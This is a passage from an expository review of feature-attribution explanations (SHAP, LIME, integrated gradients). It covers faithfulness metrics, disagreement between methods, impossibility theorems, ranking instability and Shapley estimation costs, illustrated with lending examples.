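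Faithfulness should be easier to measure on tabular data than on images, because an analyst can change one column without producing a nonsensical picture. In Pereira and colleagues' comparison, feature ablation scored far higher than Kernel SHAP and LIME on a test that works much like ablation. Most of that lead disappeared in a deletion test on the same explanations. Average scores for all three methods ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, and within any group of similarly accurate models they differed by at most about 0.04 on the cases that every model classified correctly. Either the three methods are about equally faithful or the deletion test cannot distinguish them, and the study had no random control that could settle which.

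Using different baselines for explaining and testing can avoid giving a method this sort of advantage. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) fills removed pixels with the dataset's average colour so that the test doesn't use the black baseline common in integrated gradients.

### Consistency checks on a Rashomon set

Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, tested explanations using an idea from software testing. Programmers who do not know the right output can still check that outputs relate to each other as they should. Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on California house prices and 85 on ratings of red wine. They kept the 16 housing models and 27 wine models whose error was within 15% of the best, and explained them with SHAP and LIME. The table shows how often the explanations failed five checks.

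| Check | SHAP, houses | LIME, houses | SHAP, wine | LIME, wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top feature, changing it moves both predictions the same way | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top features, each is more sensitive to its own | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
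| Changing a feature with a score near zero has little effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two scores are in proportion to the features' effects | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The explanations were clearly better than chance. The rank correlation between a feature's score and its effect on the prediction averaged 0.63 for SHAP and 0.71 for LIME on house prices, and about 0.3 for both on wine, compared with roughly zero for random scores. But the sizes of the scores did not predict the sizes of the effects well. The third check applied to at most 12% of pairs, but when two models appeared to rely on different features, the difference usually did not show in their behavior.

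Some of these failures are not errors. All five checks shift a feature by a fixed amount, so they test how sensitive the model is to that feature. SHAP instead measures how far the feature's actual value has moved the prediction from the baseline. In a linear model with independent features, a feature at its average value gets a SHAP score of zero, yet shifting it still changes the output. SHAP would fail the fourth check there even though its score is correct. LIME estimates something closer to sensitivity, which may be partly why it did slightly better. Spieker and colleagues say that a failed check calls for further analysis and does not necessarily mean that the explainer is at fault.

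### The three choices in a faithfulness test

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that such conflicts are to be expected. They write a large class of tests in one form:

faithfulness of e = 𝒜 over ω of [ ℓ(ω) ]

Here e is the explanation and ω is one comparison between the real input and an altered one. The rule ℓ measures how well the model's response to that comparison fits the explanation, and 𝒜 combines these measurements into a single number. Anyone who designs a test has to choose the comparisons, ℓ and 𝒜.

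| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the selected features | A larger fall in the score is better | Only one comparison |
| Sufficiency | The input with only the selected features | A smaller fall is better | Only one comparison |
| Insertion curve | Growing sets of top-ranked features | A higher score is better | Average |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared gap between predicted and actual change | Average |
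| Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of n features | Predicted and actual change, as a pair | Correlation |

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published metrics in this form, and each rewritten metric ranks explanations exactly as the original does. They also construct a model with four yes-or-no features, along with three explanations of one of its outputs. Infidelity ranks the first explanation highest, sufficiency the second and comprehensiveness the third. The model's score never falls when a feature is added, so the disagreement between metrics does not depend on the model behaving erratically.

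Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons why metrics disagree. People may hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as they do of fairness. The metrics may be imperfect measures of one agreed quantity, like two thermometers that differ by a degree. Or people may agree that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour, without having settled exactly what needs to be accurate. Shanklin and colleagues favour the third explanation and call faithfulness "incompletely specified".

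They mainly argue that accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim, and most explanations do not state one. An explanation that lists "salary" for Applicant One might mean that the approval depended on the salary, which is false, or that the salary was enough for approval, which is true. Comprehensiveness tests the first kind of claim and sufficiency tests the second. On this account, the two metrics can give different results without contradicting each other, and an analyst should first decide which claim the explanation is meant to convey.

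This explains the loan example well, but the argument is narrower than it may seem. Shanklin and colleagues admit a test to their framework only if it judges explanations by the model's scores on the real and altered inputs, so all the tests they admit share one standard of accuracy. ROAR does not fit because it changes the model. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal computation would reject the shared standard because they have a different idea of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to explanations that score or select features for prediction models.

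The framework also doesn't account for variation between people. It scores one explanation of one output, so an auditor must still decide how to combine the results for many applicants. A good overall average could hide differences in faithfulness between groups. Chen and colleagues use *homogeneity* to mean whether explanations are equally faithful across groups.

### How a bank selects its reasons

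Shanklin and colleagues use lending to show how a setting can narrow the choices. Lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing those reasons. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history. It compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors, and reports the k factors with the largest shares.

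This looks like a way of producing explanations, but it contains an implicit test of them. Shanklin and colleagues prove that it always selects the notice N, a list of k factors, with the highest value of

Corr over D of [ s(x) − s(x with D replaced), |N ∩ D| / k ]

where D is a random group of factors that take the reference profile's values, drawn with weights that depend on the group's size. The score s is higher for worse applications, and |N ∩ D| / k is the share of the notice's factors that belong to D. The formula is a variant of faithfulness correlation. A notice does well if the applicant's risk score tends to fall further when the group includes more of the factors it names.

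Two choices in this test need justification. One is the reference profile, which the lending setting mostly determines. The notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and show applicants where they fell short. Both aims favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just passed, which is also one of the methods that the official commentary on the credit rules suggests. The bank's procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature.

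The other choice is how to treat factors that interact, and here the setting supports conflicting answers. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley value splits the 4 equally, 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

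Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone works in this case but fails when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting one fault leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear on the notice. Applicant One's salary and savings cause the same problem for comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that handles both cases. They conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking must explain why shares of responsibility should decide what applicants learn.

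### The view that the metrics are too unreliable to use

Some researchers draw a harsher conclusion from the same disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which found some fidelity metrics "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also quote Azzolin and colleagues, who suggest that faithfulness may not even be "a sensible design goal" for neural networks that process graphs.

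Shanklin and colleagues' analysis answers only part of this criticism. It explains why comprehensiveness and sufficiency can differ without either being defective, but it does not justify tests in which black patches make the best heat maps look random or an edge detector beats methods that examine the network. Those tests fail to answer even the question they were designed for. Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the choice of replacement value is part of the question or a source of measurement error. This matters a great deal for images, because nobody has a principled account of what an absent pixel should look like.

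The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for images. It is weaker for a lender's records, because an applicant can actually have no savings, and an applicant who barely passed is a meaningful reference. Even so, the analyst has to decide what the explanation means before running the test. An analyst who decides afterwards could report that Applicant One's Shapley values have a faithfulness correlation of +1 and omit that it is −1 when features are removed one at a time.

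## What feature scores cannot deliver

Explanation methods can conflict as sharply as the metrics that test them. An analyst who runs SHAP and LIME on the same refusal may get two different lists of reasons, with no accepted way to choose between them. Some of this conflict comes from sampling noise and poor settings, which more computation or care would fix. But several mathematical results show that other problems would remain even if the analyst could calculate every score exactly.

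### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as disagreement when two methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave a feature opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, because LIME's coefficients and Shapley values are on different scales. One data scientist had seen a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

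Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

and stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both.

They used these measures to compare LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, which use the slope of a model's output and so need access to its internals. They drew enough samples for the scores to settle, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of their results. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put the same word in the same position for fewer than 10% of the top 11 words.

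LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well when scoring large segments of images, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two gradient methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement depends on how finely the analyst divides the image, although the two comparisons also involved different methods.

Krishna and colleagues then showed conflicting explanations to another 25 people, most of whom had used such methods. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it. The most common reasons for preferring a method were its theory or publication date (33%) and a better match with intuition (32%). Fourteen participants had met disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb and five had no way to resolve the conflict, so the paper's headline figure of 86% without a principled method represents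 12 people. Only two used a measure of fidelity.

### Different neighbourhoods of the same model

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain much of this disagreement. They show that eight popular methods all approximate the black box f with a simple model g, usually a weighted sum:

g* = argmin over g of E over ξ of [ ℓ(f, g, x, ξ) ]

Here x is the case, ξ is a random change to it, and ℓ is the loss, which measures how badly g matches f after the change. The methods differ only in the changes they make and the loss they use:

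| Method | Changes to the input | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Removes random features, with more weight on small changes | The model's outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Removes random features, with weights from the Shapley formula | The model's outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise to the features | The model's slopes |
| Integrated gradients | Scales all the features down together | The model's slopes |

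The loan model shows what follows. The formula 0.7 + 0.2·C gives the correct score for Applicant One and for everyone who differs from One in a single entry. For Applicant Two, it predicts 0.9 when the true score is 0.3. Han and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is unavoidable when no simple model fits f everywhere. If an explanation is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is always another in which its largest error is at least

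d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over x of the error of g at x ]

where G is the family of simple models. For the loan model and weighted sums, this minimum is 0.15. Whatever weights an analyst chooses, at least one applicant's predicted score will be wrong by 0.15 or more.

The same account fits the pattern in Krishna and colleagues' data. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which both use slopes close to the case, agreed strongly with each other. Integrated gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies each slope by the feature's value, but these two methods agreed poorly with the first two.

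Han and colleagues also tested the methods on a neural network that predicted life expectancy from national statistics. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest, which should hardly affect the prediction. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients did best, but when they added random noise, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. The results therefore depended on the type of change, much as Shanklin and colleagues found that the choice of comparison affects faithfulness metrics.

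To help people choose, Han and colleagues propose a minimum requirement that if the black box is itself a weighted sum, the explanation should recover its weights. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad do this for numerical data. LIME and Kernel SHAP, in the forms that switch features on and off, return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. They do recover the model when the inputs are yes-or-no entries, so Han and colleagues recommend them for such data. The requirement assumes that the reader wants the weights. If a feature has a weight of 3 and a value of 5, an answer of 15 is wrong for that reader but correct for one who wants to know how much the feature added compared with a value of zero.

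*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explanation methods agree more about it. This gives a developer some control over disagreement, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. The approach also doesn't help anyone explaining a model that somebody else has already trained.

### Which way to change a feature

Han and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that an explanation fails somewhere. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that SHAP and integrated gradients can fail at the case they explain. They consider two simple questions: whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output, and whether the output depends on the feature at all near this case. People use attributions to answer such questions. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of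 clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, and an applicant who earns £30,000 scores 0.50. The baseline is a person who earns £60,000. With a single feature, efficiency requires its attribution to be the applicant's score minus the baseline score. Here are three models the lender might be using:

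| Model | Score at £29,000 | Score at £31,000 | Score at £60,000 | Attribution for income | Effect of a small raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.80 | −0.30 | Score rises |
| Second | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.80 | −0.30 | Score falls |
| Third | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.20 | +0.30 | Score rises |

The first two models have the same attribution but respond to a raise in opposite ways. The third responds identically to the first, but its attribution is the opposite. If the score at £60,000 were 0.50, the attribution would be zero, even though income would still affect the score.

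The theorem extends this to models with many features, under three conditions:

- The feature can take a range of numerical values, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood that the question concerns.
- The possible models include functions made of straight-line pieces that can take any shape outside that neighbourhood. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.
- The attribution method has efficiency and *linearity*. Linearity here means that if a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

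Now take any rule that uses the attributions to decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as "rises" and "falls". Its *specificity* is its lowest chance of being right about any model of the first kind, and its *sensitivity* is its lowest chance of being right about any model of the second kind. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin and ignoring the attributions gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

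The proof constructs a model that uses only the feature in question. Linearity then reduces the problem to one feature, and efficiency makes the attribution equal to f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. The local behaviour fixes f(x), but the average also depends on outputs far from the case. Bilodeau and colleagues can therefore obtain any attribution by changing the model far from the case, without changing its behaviour nearby. Two models with opposite local behaviour can then have the same attribution, so no rule based on attributions can distinguish them.

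The theorem does not cover the loan model's yes-or-no entries. Applicant Two's attribution for salary at least has the right sign when Applicant One is the baseline.

### Simple models and real data

To test whether such failures are limited to a few unusual models, Bilodeau and colleagues examined a simple family, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the sign of the attribution differs from the sign of the slope for 25% to 50% of the models. For example, if n = 2 and the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the attribution is 0.25a − 1, which is positive only when a is above 4. The slope is 2a − 1, which is positive when a is above 0.5. The signs therefore differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which is the case for about 31% of the models.

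These figures depend on a baseline that averages about zero. If the baseline values are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the signs conflict for only about 3% of the models. Errors can therefore be common in a simple family of models, but a baseline closer to the case can make them rare.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to measure its effect on the output. They then checked whether the attributions could predict whether increasing or decreasing the feature would raise the output, and which features the output was unusually sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the table datasets,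 but no method did much better than guessing on images.

These were ordinary trained networks, so the failure is not limited to models built for a proof. But the tasks involved predicting the effects of small changes, which favors methods that use only points near the case. SHAP used the training data as its baseline, so it compared each case with the whole population. Its poor results show that this comparison is unreliable for predicting the effect of a small change. They do not show whether the comparison itself was accurate.

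### Asking the model directly

The attribution of −0.30 in the income example correctly compares the applicant with someone who earns £60,000. If the applicant wants to know what an extra £1,000 would do, the analyst can use £31,000 as the baseline. For the first model, the attribution becomes 0.50 − 0.51 = −0.01, which correctly shows that the extra £1,000 would raise the model's output by 0.01. With only one feature changed, this is the same as running the model on the new income.

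Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach when the question is precise enough. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model ignores a feature near a case, or whether a change of up to δ can move the output by at least ε. If the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature, then n random queries detect a real effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never report an effect that doesn't exist. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The cost rises steeply when features can act together. For ten features at once, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. An outside auditor may also have no way of knowing L.

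Critics can still object that the theorem treats every possible model as a serious candidate, including very irregular ones that training would be unlikely to produce. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, examine how much this matters. They call an explanation informative if it lets the reader rule out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction had left possible. The answer depends on what the reader already knows about the model:

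| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | All differentiable functions | Functions whose slopes are limited and cannot change too fast |
| Interventional SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a known depth |
| Anchors with precision below 1 | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees up to a known depth |
| Any input that gets a different decision | Decision trees of any depth, continuous functions | Decision trees up to a known depth |

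Interventional SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the case being explained. A deep enough tree can therefore put any finite set of other inputs in tiny regions of their own and give them any predictions without changing the SHAP values. Anchors with a precision of exactly 1 are an exception, because they fix the decision throughout a region even for trees of unlimited depth.

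Switching from SHAP to another method is therefore not a general solution. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying more information with the explanation, such as a limit on how fast the model's output can change. For instance, a bank could state the maximum depth of its decision tree. However, their definition of an informative explanation is weak, since an explanation qualifies even if it rules out very little. The definition also does not account for probabilities, so an "uninformative" explanation might still make some predictions more likely than others.

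### Correlated features and retraining

When a lender retrains its model, features that overlap can swap places in the ranking. Suppose again that half of all applicants have both a salary and savings and the other half have neither. Two formulas fit the lender's records equally well, one using salary and the other savings. The table gives the mean absolute interventional SHAP value of each feature.

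| Model | Salary (A) | Savings (B) | Payment record (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.6·A + 0.2·C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 + 0.6·B + 0.2·C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Average of the two | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, use this kind of conflict to prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and total at once. A *faithful* ranking follows the order of the model's own importance scores. A *stable* ranking stays the same when the lender retrains the model. A *total* ranking puts every pair of features in order. Caraker and colleagues call a total ranking "complete", but this is unrelated to efficiency, which other papers call completeness.

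The proof is short. A total ranking must place either salary or savings higher, and a stable one keeps that order for both models. But the models' scores have opposite orders, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of them. Caraker and colleagues verified this argument in Lean, a proof-checking language.

The proof requires two acceptable models that rank the features in opposite orders, but the features do not have to match exactly. Caraker and colleagues show that such models exist when the features play interchangeable roles in the data. Correlation alone does not guarantee that they exist. If salary and savings had a correlation of 0.9 but salary predicted repayment much better, every good model might rank salary first.

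Unstable rankings are common in practice. Caraker and colleagues found them in 68% of 77 public datasets, and they think the true share is higher because their survey would have missed many cases. They warn that income might rank as a credit model's main factor after one training run and the debt-to-income ratio after the next, even if only the random seed changes.

When two features are correlated, the type of model affects how uneven their scores are. Boosted trees learn in sequence, so whichever feature the first tree uses supplies most of the information the two share. Under simplifying assumptions, Caraker and colleagues predict that this feature appears in 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many splits as the other, where ρ is the correlation between the two. At ρ = 0.9 the predicted ratio is 5.3, but they measured only 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees with three levels, so the formula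 is a poor guide to the size of the effect. The trees in a random forest learn separately, which spreads the importance much more evenly.

### What averaging over models explains

Caraker and colleagues propose training many models with different random seeds and averaging their importance scores. In the example above, salary and savings then tie at 0.15. This makes the ranking stable, but it no longer orders every pair of features. With real data the averages are almost never exactly equal, so the analyst needs a statistical test to decide which pairs to report as tied.

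On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, the order of two overlapping features differed between runs 18.7% of the time for single models, and 3.7% of the time with averages over 25 models. An alternative that declines to rank features with overlapping confidence intervals reached 3.1%, but it ranked only about 22 of the 40 pairs. To keep reversals below 5%, the number of models has to be at least

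M = 2.71·σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average gap between the two features' scores and σ is how much that gap varies from model to model. Caraker and colleagues' summary states that 25 models bring reversals below 1%, but their own results do not support this. One pair of features in a breast cancer dataset still changed order 29.8% of the time with 25 models.

An average over many models may not explain the one the lender uses. Suppose the lender has deployed the formula with salary and refuses an applicant with savings, a clean record and no salary, who scores 0.3. The averaged ranking puts savings level with salary and above the payment record, but savings don't matter at all in the deployed model. Ranking them above the payment record is therefore wrong for this model, even though the two features are not correlated. Caraker and colleagues write that averaging stays faithful for features from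 different groups, but this is true only of the average over models.

They distinguish explanations of one model from explanations of what a type of model tends to learn. For a deployed model, they advise reporting its own SHAP values, with a warning about instability, alongside the average across models. A refused applicant needs the deployed model's values, since the lender has to give the reasons for the decision it made. The average is more useful to a researcher studying which factors are associated with repayment, who would be wrong to dismiss savings because one model did not use them.

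A lender could close the gap by deploying the average of the models' scores as well. Shapley values are additive, so averaging the models' signed values for an applicant gives exactly the averaged model's Shapley values. The averaged model here is 0.1 + 0.3·A + 0.3·B + 0.2·C, and the applicant with savings and a clean record would score 0.6 and get the loan. The lender would then be changing its decisions to make them easier to explain, and would need to check that the new decisions were at least as good as the old ones.

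Consistency checks by Spieker and colleagues suggest that some differences between explanations may not reflect the models at all. Averaging may remove some of this misleading variation.

### Robustness to small input changes

People also want similar applicants to receive similar explanations. One common measure is the largest change in the explanation φ within a small distance r of the case:

max-sensitivity = max over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

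Lower values mean a more robust explanation, but Chen and colleagues point out that a constant explanation would get a perfect score of zero. A faithful explanation can also score badly. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) notes that any accurate explanation of an unstable model must be unstable too.

Suppose a lender adds 0.6 to the score of anyone who earns at least £20,000. Compared with a baseline of no income, income contributes 0 for an applicant who earns £19,900 and 0.6 for one who earns £20,100. An explanation that gives income the same contribution for both applicants must be wrong by at least 0.3 for one of them. In general, if the correct contributions for two similar cases differ by D and the explanation's values for them differ by at most s, its error for at least one case is (D − s)/2 or more.

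Robustness and faithfulness do not always conflict. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* showed in theory and in experiments that the right amount of smoothing can improve both. Take the function f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x), which is almost a straight line with tiny ripples. Its slope swings between −9 and 11 over very short distances. Where the slope is 11, it predicts that increasing x by 0.1 will raise the output by 1.1, but the actual rise is between 0.08 and 0.12. The average slope over nearby points is about 1, which predicts a rise of 0.1. The average is more stable and describes changes of this size better. Günther and colleagues use similar functions to show that a single gradient can be uninformative even when a model is nearly linear.

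Smoothing works here because the ripples are irrelevant to a change of 0.1. It does harm when it averages across a real jump, as it would at the £20,000 threshold. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) argues that the balance between faithfulness and robustness should depend on the task. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) gives a similar example of an image classifier that relies partly on background noise. Someone who wants to understand the classifier may need to see the noisy pixels, but someone who also wants to understand the objects in the pictures needs an explanation that omits those pixels.

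Scores that combine several kinds of robustness have the same limits. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose the index 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average change in an explanation after small disturbances such as input noise, retraining or adding a redundant column. They intend it to complement tests of faithfulness, not replace them. A constant explanation would again score a perfect 1.

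Their test for redundant columns also penalises a deliberate property of Shapley values. When salary and savings always occur together, the original loan formula gives them 0.15 each for Applicant One. If the analyst merges the two columns, the result gets 0.3. The index counts the difference between 0.15 and 0.3 as unreliability, although it follows from the rule that interchangeable features share credit equally.

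Changing the model can sometimes reduce the conflict. Chen and colleagues report that adversarial training, which teaches a model to give steady outputs when someone disturbs its inputs, can make explanations more faithful and less sensitive. A lender could also replace the jump at £20,000 with a gradual rise. Until it does, an explanation that shows the jump is more useful to an applicant who earns £19,900, because earning another £100 would raise their score by 0.6.

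## What an accurate explanation costs to compute

The problems in the previous section remain even with exact scores. Analysts usually have only estimates, because computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every group of features. The loan model's three features form 2³ = 8 groups, but twenty features form 1,048,576 and thirty form 1,073,741,824.

Without knowledge of the model's structure, computing exact Shapley values requires the model's output for every group of features. Each group's output enters every feature's Shapley value with a nonzero weight, so an unexpected output for a single omitted group would change all the values. Each group may also need several queries, because interventional Shapley values fill in the features outside the group with data from different applicants and average the results. With 50 such applicants, thirty features would take about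 54 billion evaluations.

### What access to the model changes

An analyst who can see inside the model can sometimes avoid this count. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for every problem whose proposed solutions are easy to check, such as finding a school timetable without clashes. A problem is *#P-hard* if it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any of these easy-to-check problems. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard or #P-hard problem.

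Marzouk and colleagues worked out where the versions of SHAP fall:

| Model | Fixed baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, single decision trees, and ensembles that add up their trees' outputs | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial if features are independent, NP-hard for a dataset |
| Ensembles whose trees vote on a class | NP-hard | #P-hard if features are independent, NP-hard for a dataset | As for interventional |
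| Neural networks | Intractable | Intractable | Intractable |

Additivity helps to explain the gap between the first two rows. When the score is the sum of the trees' outputs, the analyst can explain each tree separately, but this does not work when the trees vote. A lender that uses boosted trees may therefore be able to compute exact values in a reasonable time for the score but not for the approval. These are worst-case results for exact values, so they do not rule out fast computation for a particular network, or good estimates.

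A sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees a decision. According to Bassan and colleagues, finding the smallest one is NP-hard even for a decision tree, where interventional Shapley values are tractable. It is harder still for a neural network, because the search must find a set and also check it against every possible input. Finding a reason that merely contains no unnecessary feature takes polynomial time for a tree. Even that becomes NP-hard if the reason only has to hold with a given probability, because fixing another feature can make the decision less certain.

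Bassan and colleagues found that this obstacle does not arise for global reasons, which must preserve the decision on average over all inputs. Fixing another feature never lowers that average, so a program can safely drop features one at a time. With a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any black-box model. An auditor can therefore get a guaranteed reason for the model's general behaviour even when an applicant cannot get one for a refusal.

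### Sampling the orders

*Permutation sampling* estimates Shapley values directly from their definition:

1. Put the features in a random order.
2. Start from the baseline and add the features one by one, querying the model each time.
3. Record how much each feature changes the output.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the changes.

For Applicant One, the payment record adds 0.2 in every order, so one order gives its exact contribution. Salary adds either 0.6 or nothing, with equal probability, so its contribution has a standard deviation of 0.3. After m orders, the standard error of the salary estimate is 0.3/√m, which is 0.03 for 100 orders and 0.003 for 10,000, so reducing the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many queries.

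Sampling error matters when a lender must list the main reasons for a refusal. If the scores for the fourth and fifth reasons differ by 0.02 and the standard error is 0.03, the list could change from one run to the next. Reducing the error to 0.005 would take 36 times as many feature orders.

No fast method can guarantee an estimate of every feature's Shapley value to within, say, 10%. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) explains that this kind of guarantee is NP-hard. An estimate within 10% of zero has to be exactly zero, so the method would have to identify every feature whose value is zero. Researchers instead try to keep the total error across features small.

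### KernelSHAP as a regression

In permutation sampling, each recorded change informs the estimate for only one feature. KernelSHAP uses every queried group for all the features at once. It relies on a theorem that the Shapley values are the numbers φ that minimise

Σ over S of w(|S|) · [ v(S) − v(∅) − Σφᵢ for i in S ]², with w(s) = 1 / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ]

subject to the φᵢ summing to v(N) − v(∅). The sum covers every group except the empty and full ones, and C(n, s) is the number of groups of size s. This is a weighted linear regression, like LIME's, with weights that make the coefficients equal the Shapley values. KernelSHAP fits it to a sample of groups.

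The estimates depend heavily on which groups the analyst samples. If the analyst has queried the empty and full groups for Applicant One and can query only four more, the groups {A}, {B}, {C} and {A, B} give estimates of 0.36, 0.36 and 0.08 for salary, savings and payment record. Replacing {B} with {B, C} gives the exact values, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2.

The second sample consists of two pairs in which each group contains the features that the other lacks. Fumagalli and colleagues proved why such *paired sampling* works. Any game v splits into an odd part and an even part, where Sᶜ is the set of features outside S:

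v_odd(S) = [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)] / 2 and v_even(S) = [v(S) + v(Sᶜ)] / 2

The even part contributes nothing to any Shapley value, because what a feature adds to one group cancels what it adds to another. With paired samples, the regression fits the two parts separately, so the even part cannot distort the estimates. If features interact only two at a time, as salary and savings do, paired KernelSHAP recovers the exact values once it has enough pairs. In Musco and Witter's experiments with varying sample sizes, pairing cut the squared error to about a quarter or less of its unpaired level.

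*Leverage SHAP*, Musco and Witter's own method, also changes which groups the analyst queries. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large groups more often than medium-sized ones. With 30 features, it is about eight times as likely to draw a group of one as a group of 15. Leverage SHAP samples groups according to a standard measure of how much each data point influences a regression, which makes every group size equally likely. The number of queries needed for a near-optimal fit then grows slightly faster than the number of features. On eight datasets, Leverage SHAP's average error was about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library. The guarantee of a near-optimal fit is weaker for models with strong interactions between features, because a linear regression fits those models poorly.

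### Estimators that fit a surrogate

A surrogate is a simpler model that predicts the black box's output from the list of features present. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, fit boosted trees to the queried groups and use additivity to correct them:

φᵢ(v) = φᵢ(g) + φᵢ(v − g)

The surrogate g is tree-based, so the analyst can calculate its Shapley values exactly. Only the second term, which covers the part of v that the surrogate misses, needs sampling. This term is small if the surrogate fits well. The method fits each surrogate on one part of the sample and corrects it on another, so that errors do not bias the estimate.

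With 40 queries per feature on eight datasets, its average squared error was 11 times lower than permutation sampling's, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. However, on the datasets with 30 or more features, the model being explained was a random forest, which may favour a surrogate made of trees.

*OddSHAP*, which Fumagalli and colleagues introduced in February 2026, combines a surrogate with paired sampling. It fits boosted trees to paired queries to find the strongest interactions that involve an odd number of features. It then runs a regression that includes those interactions as well as the individual features. They tested it on eight games, each consisting of a model and a way of removing features, and explained 30 predictions per game. The table shows mean squared errors for four of the games at about 100 queries per feature, in units of 0.00001:

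| Method | Text sentiment (14 features) | Image (16) | Cancer (30) | Health survey (79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 | 11 | 350 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 62 |
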